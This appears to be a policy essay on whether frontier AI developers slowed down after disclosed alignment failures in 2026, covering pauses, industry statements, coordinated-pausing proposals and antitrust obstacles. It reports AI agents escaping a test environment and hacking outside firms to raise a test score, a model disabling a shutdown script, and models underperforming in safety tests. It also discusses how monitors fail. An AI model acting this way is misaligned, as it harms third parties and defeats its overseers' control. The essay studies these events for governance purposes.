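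| Mirror life | A few laboratories with this aim | Grants; no product | Yes, for anyone who succeeded | Partly, through funders and publications | Compelling evidence of safety |
| Frontier AI | About five leading developers, plus others close behind | Very large, with products already on sale | Only if they rely on the same safety method | Hardly, without access to the companies' computers | None that all developers share |

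AI resembles drug development most closely in its funding and competition. A few rich companies work in parallel on similar methods, so the others can learn a good deal from one company's failure. But drug trials take place in hospitals and regulators oversee them, so a company can hardly hide that it has abandoned one. An AI developer could announce a pause and keep training a model in private.

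Some leading AI practitioners have asked for limits on their own work, as leading biologists did with recombinant DNA. The biologists asked before an industry had formed around the method, whereas AI companies already have investors, customers and thousands of employees who expect them to grow.

In the H5N1 case, as in AI, only a small number of people had to agree. But the H5N1 researchers relied on public grants, while AI companies raise their own money, so a government that wanted to stop the companies would need laws rather than a funding decision.

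Mirror life is more like AI systems that nobody has built yet than today's AI models. Developers might find it easier to give up a specific future step than to withdraw a product they already sell.

The three research pauses are better evidence of how people respond to dangerous capabilities than of how they respond to failed safety methods. They also cannot show how often calls for a pause succeed, because people tend to forget the calls that nobody answered.

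### A failed drug and a misaligned model

A failed drug loses most of its value, but a misaligned model may still write good software and answer customers' questions, and people may keep paying for it.

An example with invented numbers shows how a rival's failure can lead a company to drop a drug. Suppose the drug will earn $500 million if it works and nothing if it fails, and finishing development will cost $60 million. If the company thinks the drug has a 30 percent chance of working, it expects to gain $90 million (0.3 × $500 million − $60 million), so it continues. Then a rival's similar drug fails, and the company lowers its estimate to 10 percent. It now expects to lose $10 million, so it stops development.

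Now suppose an AI model will earn $500 million if its alignment method works and $450 million if it doesn't, because a few customers leave. With the same cost and the same 30 percent chance of success, the developer expects to gain $405 million. If a rival's failure lowers that chance to 10 percent, the expected gain falls by only $10 million, to $395 million, compared with a fall of $100 million in the first case. On commercial grounds, the developer should still carry on, and it would have reason to stop only if a misaligned model earned less than about $11 million.

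The drug loses value partly because American law has required companies since 1962 to show that a new drug works before they can sell it. If regulators could keep misaligned models off the market, as Amodei has proposed for dangerous ones, a failed alignment method would threaten a developer's income just as a failed trial threatens a drug company's. Rivals would then have a selfish reason to read each other's negative results closely.

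Customers already punish some kinds of misalignment. A business will soon stop paying for a coding assistant that pretends to have fixed a bug. But customers are unlikely to notice when a model deliberately underperforms in safety tests, so commercial pressure may push developers to fix the visible faults first and leave the hidden ones.

Stopping also means something different in the two industries. The average project in Krieger's data belonged to a company that had already developed 164 projects, so a company that dropped one could move its staff and money to another. Krieger estimates that learning from rivals redirected more than $2 billion of research spending this way. The companies did not necessarily do less research. Similarly, a frontier developer that reads about a rival's failed safeguard can try a different safeguard while it continues training the same model.

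## What AI developers did after the disclosures of 2026

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had misbehaved, and their leaders called for a slower pace. An earlier call for a pause had changed almost nothing. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. No laboratory paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company four months later. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that research continued, and today's systems are far more powerful than the original GPT-4.

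The letter based its case on general concerns rather than any particular failure. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has since explained why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. He said that models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so developers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought the models had become worth studying and developers needed the time.

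### The Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Nolan reports that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype, and said it had never planned to release it.

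The disclosure was a negative alignment result, because the models had ignored the limits of their task and OpenAI's controls had failed to contain them. It also showed how well the models could hack, which could have encouraged rivals to speed up.

OpenAI made the disclosure without a formal policy on when to publish such things. In September, Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, said the company was still working on one, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

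Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that Anthropic and Meta had seen models escape from test environments. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, documented 19 unauthorised actions during its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of them, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The count doesn't show which company's models misbehave more often, because the number of tests is missing, but it made the Hugging Face incident harder to dismiss as one company's carelessness.

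"Pacing the Frontier", the statement by AI company employees, came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. By the end of that day, 1,134 people had signed, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Nearly a quarter of the signatories (267) withheld their names.

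In the statement, the signatories asked only for help building the tools for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had helped with the wording. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes the endorsement, in which OpenAI said it expected the need for pacing to arise "at some point in the future". Signing required almost nothing of the companies, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would slow down.

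### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI's actions are better evidence. Right after the incident, it stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It let each project resume once that project met new security rules.

On 7 August OpenAI announced a second problem. Its next model, Astra, had done so well in tests that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.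 Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while others carried on.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company trained smaller models and looked for more evidence that they were aligned. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had also moved resources to safety.

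OpenAI gave two main reasons for slowing down: the break-in, which was a failure of alignment and control, and Astra's hacking ability, which was a capability finding. In July, more than a week before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra, Altman said the break-in had forced the company to pause training. At least some of the pause was therefore a response to the break-in alone.

The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored the work it considered riskiest. It now monitors all training and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

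If a research team has a fixed amount of computing power and monitoring all its work adds 20 percent to the computing it needs, 83 percent (1/1.2) is left for research. Over a year, the team loses nearly nine weeks of work, whereas the pause took two. Nine weeks is an upper estimate, since OpenAI monitors only part of its computing and can buy more. But unlike a pause, a monitoring requirement keeps taking time for as long as the company enforces it.

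OpenAI released Astra, as GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, 16 days after describing the pause.

### Pachocki's essay

Three days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published "An Alien Mind", the essay in which he said he hoped for voluntary slowdowns. He also explained in it what was wrong with the two main ways of training a model to be aligned.

One approach is to reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, usually with another AI grading the behaviour against a written set of principles. This works well on average but can fail in situations that the training did not cover. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents had learned a rule against manipulating people but not the general principle behind it, so they kept to the rule while doing other things that were plainly outside their task.

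The other method trains a model on examples of good conduct, or draws on the better parts of its existing training data, and relies on the model to generalise. The weakness is that when developers later train the model hard on difficult goals, it can learn to distort its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves them. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

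Because neither method is reliable, he considers checking a model's alignment arguably more important than training it. OpenAI has mainly relied on chain-of-thought monitoring for this. The idea is to reward a model only for its results and never for its written reasoning, so that training gives it no direct reason to hide bad intentions there. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from customers, mainly so that nobody would later be tempted to train that reasoning to look nice. Pachocki expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on whether developers can trust their monitoring.

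Pachocki's essay provides little evidence. He writes that "our evaluations indicate" that OpenAI can rely less on this monitoring, but he gives no figures, so a rival could not work out how much less reliable it had become or run the same test. The safety documents that OpenAI published for Astra are more useful because they describe actual tests. The essay should still count for something, because Pachocki has excellent access and an obvious commercial reason to say the opposite, but it isn't a documented result.

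Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also says that the company directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Yet he does not think that greatly accelerating this research is the right choice for the research community as a whole. The race he describes is a clear example of a prisoner's dilemma.

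### Amodei's essay and the response

On 8 September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 percent, and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The same day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America could not pause because China would not.

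Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" four days later. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers.

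He also wrote that every frontier company, including his competitors, should "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them" (OAI-HF is his abbreviation for the incident). A published failure can slow a race only if rivals react this way.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
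3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not slow development. Amodei also said that pacing did not mean halting training.

Berkowitz followed the day's response to the essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. in New York. An hour later Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". At 12:30 Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. In these short endorsements, none of the three said how much slower anyone should go, and Berkowitz observed that the companies had yet to agree on what "slow" meant.

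Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News.

### The White House accord

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the companies committed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. The one-page accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations" but specifies no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments.

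Audits can show whether a company is careful, but they do not limit how fast it trains its models. Basu sums up the terms as an instruction for companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, treated the matter as largely settled.

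On the day of the signing, OpenAI introduced products meant to let AI work more independently. It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

### What the companies did next

The table sets the main acts of restraint beside the main advances.

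| Period in 2026 | Restraint | Advance |
|---|---|---|
| Late July and August | OpenAI pauses some training and puts its largest planned run on hold | OpenAI prepares Astra for release |
| September | OpenAI calls off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra and reveals a stronger, unreleased model |
| October | Anthropic admits its first team of outside evaluators | Google presents Gemini 4 Argon; OpenAI describes resuming frontier training |
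| November | Anthropic delays its next model and stops general releases of new frontier models | Anthropic announces Claude Fable 5.2 |

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a negative alignment result slowing a developer down. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the launch after the model failed its safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Nobody had been hurt and no outside company had been hacked, so OpenAI could have kept quiet and adjusted the model. But the delay was short. By early December the security company Gray Swan had included a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

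The training pause was also temporary. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described "resuming frontier training with stronger defenses". So at least some of the suspended work was restarting about nine weeks after the August statement, although OpenAI may have restarted its largest planned run later than the rest.

Release dates are a poor guide to how fast a company's research is moving. A company can hold back a product while its research continues, or release a product finished before a pause began. On 8 September, five days after Astra's release, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics.

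Anthropic announced the most detailed measures in Amodei's second essay, on 30 November. The company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that it was also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment and security, in addition to dozens who had already moved. It had stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Amodei presented these steps as experiments and did not promise to continue them permanently.

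In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, but that Anthropic had decided its next generation of models needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". That is an admission that its methods were not good enough for what it planned to build. Rivals would have learned more if Anthropic had said which tests its methods had failed, or by how much.

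Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model to improve its successors for the first 14 days after training. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this delay absurdly short. He had compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and thought Anthropic's promise was like slowing to 85 when it should stop.

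Häggström supposes that six more generations of models separate today's AI from a dangerous level of capability. Six voluntary waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days, which would add up to between 360 and 540 days. He had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and only the legally required waits would roughly meet that goal. These totals are maximums, because researchers can keep improving AI in other ways during each wait.

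Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects more broadly to Amodei's hope of starting a "race to the top", in which careful companies attract the best staff and force others to copy them. Amodei admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks that even the "top" is far from safe enough, so a race to the top is not worth the acceleration that comes with it.

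### Whether the pace changed

The best measurement of speed is METR's November finding that progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025.

This does not show that Anthropic broke its word. METR compared the situation in October, before the delay, with a period that had ended a year earlier, so much of the acceleration could have come before Amodei called for a slower pace. Anthropic had also reported slowing part of its training by late September, and nobody knows how fast it would have gone otherwise.

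But the estimate does show how small a six-week delay is. Suppose that Anthropic kept up its October speed for a year but made no progress for six weeks. In the other 46 weeks, at double speed, it would make 92 weeks' worth of progress at the old speed, so its average for the year would still be 1.77 times the old pace. It would have to stop for 26 weeks to bring that average back down to the old pace. The actual delay affects only pretraining, so other work on its models can continue, and the slowdown is probably smaller than in this example.

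Amodei judges the delay by a different standard, calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, it would be giving up about half its lead. Both descriptions can be right, since six weeks could be a large loss for one company and still give the world very little extra time.

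METR's figure covers one company, and no comparable estimate exists for the other developers before and after the summer. OpenAI's pauses are self-reported, and release dates mostly reflect decisions made months earlier.

### Why the calls came when they did

Even when a company slowed down, a published failure may not have been the reason. Sceptics have offered several other explanations, and the order of events helps to distinguish between them.

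The Hugging Face incident cannot explain the first calls for a slowdown. Quartz (2026) reported that on 4 June, nearly seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The incident could explain OpenAI's actions, since the company began stopping work almost at once. According to a New York Times report that Basu describes, OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months before the models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the internal warnings had little effect until the models had attacked someone outside the company.

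Growing capabilities explain more of the talk. In June Anthropic said that its Claude models were writing over 80 percent of its code and might soon be able to design their successors. Faster progress was also the first of Amodei's two reasons in September. This makes it harder to credit published failures with the change in mood. But the two explanations overlap, because a company that was sure it could control its models would have less reason to fear more capable ones.

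Before Coxon resigned, OpenAI had paused training, Pachocki had published his essay, and New York State Assembly lawmakers had joined colleagues from other states in asking the companies to agree on a pace. The Associated Press noted, in a story carried by ABC News, that the industry's leaders reached their consensus after he left. His resignation could therefore account for the rush in the middle of September, but not for these earlier steps.

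Sacks suspected an "election-season psyop", meaning a trick to influence voters before the congressional elections on 3 November. But Amodei's second essay and Anthropic's delay came almost four weeks after the vote, so Sacks's theory explains them poorly, even if it explains what happened in September.

The case that share offerings were a motive is stronger, at least for Anthropic. Its June proposal appeared three days after it filed to go public, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think the proposal was "a genuine call to slow down". Others saw Anthropic's warnings about its own models as marketing, according to To Vima.

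*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record. It announced the training delay 11 days later. The timing can be read in Anthropic's favour, because it no longer needed to impress buyers, or against it, because it waited until it had their money. Parekh cites a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, so the delay may have cost Anthropic less than it seemed to. There is also some evidence against the theory that the delay was marketing. Some of Anthropic's investors had wanted Amodei to talk less about doom, and OpenAI put off its own share sale.

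The timing is consistent with fear of regulation. In September, members of Congress were pleading with their leaders to stay in session and act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that by the end of November, power in Washington was about to shift and calls for restrictions were growing.

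Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. The charge fits Anthropic's latest proposals less well, because a company that only wanted to prevent tougher laws would be unlikely to make them. Amodei wants federal law to let states go further in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules.

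The incident is the best explanation for OpenAI's first pause, and the failed tests explain the cancelled launch. The wider calls for a slowdown probably had several causes, with growing capabilities and the threat of regulation among the most important. A failure at one company made it easier for its rivals to say that everyone should slow down, but it is much less clear that it made any of them slow down.

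### One company or the whole industry

When one company slows down, the world gains only as much time as its rivals' distance behind it allows. Suppose that A would build a dangerous model in 30 weeks and B in 34. If A alone waits six weeks, B gets there first, and the dangerous model arrives only four weeks later than it would have. In general,

time gained = the smaller of A's delay and A's lead

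If both developers wait six weeks, the world gains the full six weeks and A keeps its lead. The formula assumes that B does not speed up when it sees a chance to overtake A.

By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had each slowed some of their work. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX do not appear to have announced a comparable pause in training, although two of their leaders had endorsed Amodei's essay. Anthropic wants other companies to follow its example, and Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether any would.

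The two companies that slowed down did so at mostly different times. OpenAI stopped work in July and August and was resuming frontier training by late October, while Anthropic postponed its pretraining from November to January. Each company could therefore make progress while the other waited, and neither had made its pause depend on what the other did.

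## Agreeing in advance what a failure sets off

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each decided alone when to slow down. Developers could instead agree in advance to all stop if a particular finding emerged. They could probably agree on a fair rule more easily while none of them knew whose model would trigger it first. After a failure, the company with the faulty model would want everyone to stop, while its rivals would want only that company to pause.

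### How coordinated pausing would work

Alaga and Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, published the most detailed plan of this kind in 2023. They call it coordinated pausing, and it has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at finding software flaws or designing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops work on similar models. The developer also holds back their release, restricts access to similar models already on sale, and stops publishing related research.
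3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the failed model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed, and tries to make it safer.
5. Work restarts once the model meets a safety threshold. This could be stricter than the threshold that started the pause, with harder and more varied tests.

The 2023 open letter called for a single six-month halt. A coordinated pause would start only when a model failed, and it could happen several times.

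The plan comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who is in charge:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who tells the other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Everyone sees the published results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
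| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator, with fines | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett see voluntary pausing as a stopgap, because a company can ignore public pressure when enough money is at stake. A contract is stronger, but a company can break it and pay the penalty. If a pause would cost a developer $2 billion and the penalty is $500 million, the developer saves money by carrying on. Alaga and Schuett therefore suggest tying penalties to revenue. They think a mutual auditor offers the best balance between what would help and what developers might accept, and they want governments to eventually require pausing by law.

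Developers could abuse any of these versions. A company that had fallen behind might trigger a pause to catch up, and a leader might trigger one to hold its rivals back. A company could also spend the pause improving its methods on small models, then make a sudden leap when the pause ended. The rules would therefore have to limit capabilities research as well as new releases.

### Adapting the plan to failed alignment

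The plan needs several changes before it can handle negative alignment results, starting with the threshold. A capability test checks whether a model can do something, and a single clear success may be enough to settle that. An alignment test usually measures how often a model misbehaves. The measured rate depends on the situations the testers choose, and a model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested.

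A threshold is easier to set for a narrow claim about one safeguard. Suppose a developer claims that its monitor catches 90 percent of a model's hidden misbehaviour. An auditor plants 200 examples among ordinary records, and the monitor fails if it catches 170 or fewer. A monitor that catches 90 percent would fail this test about 2 percent of the time, one that catches 80 percent would fail about 97 percent of the time, and one that catches 85 percent would fail about half the time. Developers who cared about a drop to 85 percent would need a larger test. The planted examples may also be easier to catch than a capable model's own attempts to hide something.

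It is also difficult to decide which other models should stop. Alaga and Schuett suggest counting models as similar if they share an architecture, size, training data or amount of computing power, but they leave the exact measure open. None of these is a good guide when an alignment method fails, because very different models can depend on the same method. If chain-of-thought monitoring stopped working at one company, every frontier model might count as similar.

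Few developers would agree to stop everything because of one rival's test. A milder rule would give them 30 days to run the same test on their own models, and only those that failed it or did not run it would pause. A developer could still argue that its own version was different, as Novartis did with its Alzheimer's drug, but it would have to prove this within the 30 days. The auditor would need to keep the test examples secret, or developers could train their monitors to catch those examples and little else.

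When a safeguard fails, developers should also publish what went wrong, so that others can look for the same fault. This reverses the rule for dangerous capabilities, where holding back research makes sense because the details could help others build them.

The pause should also cover work inside the company. If a monitor fails, the most worrying uses may be internal ones, such as writing the code that trains the model's successor. The developer should stop any work that relied on the monitor, though its researchers would still need to run the model in isolation to study the failure.

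The conditions for restarting development are the hardest part of an agreement to write. A company can sometimes keep a dangerous capability in a model and control who uses it, but a failed alignment method may have no replacement. A commentary from the National University of Singapore complained that Anthropic's call in June for the option of a pause left open what alignment research would have to achieve before development could resume, and who would verify it.

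The agreement could let work restart when a new safeguard passes the test the old one failed, plus another test the developer has not seen. It could also set a time limit, after which the pause would end unless an independent panel renewed it. A limit would make the agreement easier to sign, as it probably did for the bird flu researchers, but a company might then just wait for the pause to end.

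### False alarms

Safety tests sometimes signal a failure when nothing is wrong. Suppose that five developers each run four tests a year, and that each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If all the safeguards are sound, the chance of at least one needless pause in a year is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent

On average, there would be one needless pause a year. If each pause lasted six weeks and applied to all five companies, the industry would lose more than a tenth of its working time to mistakes. Developers would soon leave such an agreement or start choosing tests they were sure to pass.

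The developers could require an independent repeat of any failed test before everyone stops. A sound safeguard would then cause a pause only if it failed twice by accident, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. The chance of a needless pause in a year falls to 1 − 0.9975²⁰, or about 5 percent.

The repeat also makes it easier to miss real failures. If a test detects a real failure 80 percent of the time, two tests in a row will both detect it only 64 percent of the time. Developers could do better by running every test twice, with a third test to settle any disagreement:

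| Rule for a joint pause | Chance of a needless pause in a year | Chance of missing a real failure |
|---|---|---|
| One failed test | 64 percent | 20 percent |
| A failed test and a failed repeat | 5 percent | 36 percent |
| Two failures out of three | 14 percent | 10 percent |

The last rule beats a single test on both counts, but it takes about 42 tests a year instead of 20. The extra tests may be a small burden compared with stopping five companies.

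A confirmed failure is also much stronger evidence than a single failed test. Suppose one in twenty tested safeguards has really failed. If a safeguard fails one test, the chance that the failure is real is only about 46 percent, so a rival would have good reason to object to stopping. If it also fails a repeat of the test, the chance rises to about 93 percent.

These figures assume that the repeat is independent. Google DeepMind's researchers found Gemini disabling a shutdown script because its instructions were confusing. Another team using the same instructions would probably have got the same result. If half of all false alarms come from faults in the test, repeating it cuts the yearly chance of a needless pause only to 41 percent. A different team should therefore design its own test of the same claim.

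Repeating the test takes time, and a dangerous model might stay in use in the meantime. The agreement could require the developer whose safeguard failed to stop at once, and the others to stop only if the repeat confirms the failure. A false alarm would then stop one company for a few weeks instead of all five. But a developer that tested more often would also stop more often, so the auditor should set the same testing schedule for everyone.

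### What developers have already promised

No frontier developer appears to have signed such an agreement. The closest is a passage in Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself*, which raised the option of a pause. Anthropic wrote that if systems existed to verify a slowdown, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

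The table compares this statement with three companies' safety frameworks, which are their published policies on which findings require which safeguards or a halt.

| Commitment | Does alignment evidence trigger a pause? | How does it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June 2026 statement | It names no trigger | Anthropic expects to pause if others verifiably do |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | No fixed result does, though Anthropic must publish reports on risks that include misalignment | Anthropic promises to delay development if it believes that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant |
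| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Only indirectly: the thresholds concern capabilities, but good alignment can count as one of the safeguards a capable model needs | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | Partly: one set of thresholds concerns a model's ability to undermine human control | Google may adopt some measures only if other developers adopt similar ones |

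None of the four names an alignment test whose failure alone would require the company to stop training. Google's thresholds come closest, but they measure whether a model could escape control, not whether the methods for keeping it well-behaved have failed. Companies can act on alignment evidence without a written rule, as OpenAI did when it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, but rivals cannot predict or rely on such decisions.

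All four depend on what rivals do. Under its June statement, Anthropic would be more cautious if its rivals were, while the OpenAI and Google clauses allow less caution if rivals are careless. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only while it is ahead, so a company close behind that found the same failure would have no matching duty to delay.

OpenAI's charter contains an older promise that also depends on rivals. OpenAI commits to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, cares about safety, and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the charter does not define how close a project must be or which projects would qualify. It gives only an example of being close, a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

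Anthropic's statement also has a gap. If all five leading developers promised to pause whenever the others did, they could all keep that promise by carrying on, because none of them would have to pause first. A shared trigger would solve this, because a confirmed failure would require every company to stop at the same moment. The companies could also make the agreement take effect only once all of them had signed, so that no company would be bound alone. Anthropic accepts that developers would have to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who judges whether either condition has been met, but it left all three questions open.

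New laws might not fill the gap. OpenAI's global affairs chief wrote in September that the company wants Congress to pass mandatory, "capability-based" safety rules (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Rules based only on capabilities would do nothing when an alignment method failed.

### Why a pause could be illegal

Competitors who agree to stop working on their products may be breaking US antitrust law, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are usually in this group, and a court could easily see a joint pause as such an agreement, according to Felstead's *Can Frontier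 AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026).

Safety may not be a valid defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. AI developers would be making a very similar argument.

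Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against years of litigation and the risk of paying three times the damages. State attorneys general could also sue, even if the federal government chose not to.

The legal risk depends on the version of the plan. Voluntary pausing carries little risk, because a company that stops on its own has made no agreement. A pausing agreement carries the most. A mutual auditor is easier to defend, since each developer signs a contract only with the auditor, but one company's failed test would still halt another's work. If Congress made pausing compulsory, most of the risk would disappear, because developers would be obeying a law rather than conspiring with each other.

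The features that make a pause work are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. To trust one another, the developers need firm commitments, a duty to report failures, checks on compliance and penalties for cheating. A plaintiff could use each of these to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

Four consumers have already made a similar case with much less evidence. On 18 September 2026 they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, accusing them of agreeing to slow down. They allege that this harmed paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The complaint cites no secret documents, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' endorsements as acceptance, and alleges a deal "proposed in public,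 accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

The suit may fail, since the endorsements were vague and set no limits on anyone's work. Even so, developers' public statements, which help rivals trust that everyone has accepted the bad news, can now become evidence in court.

### Whether developers need an exemption

Amodei wrote that developers would need a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law, which is weaker than saying that no exemption is needed. He may well be right that companies can already share safety tests, but agreeing to halt training is legally much riskier.

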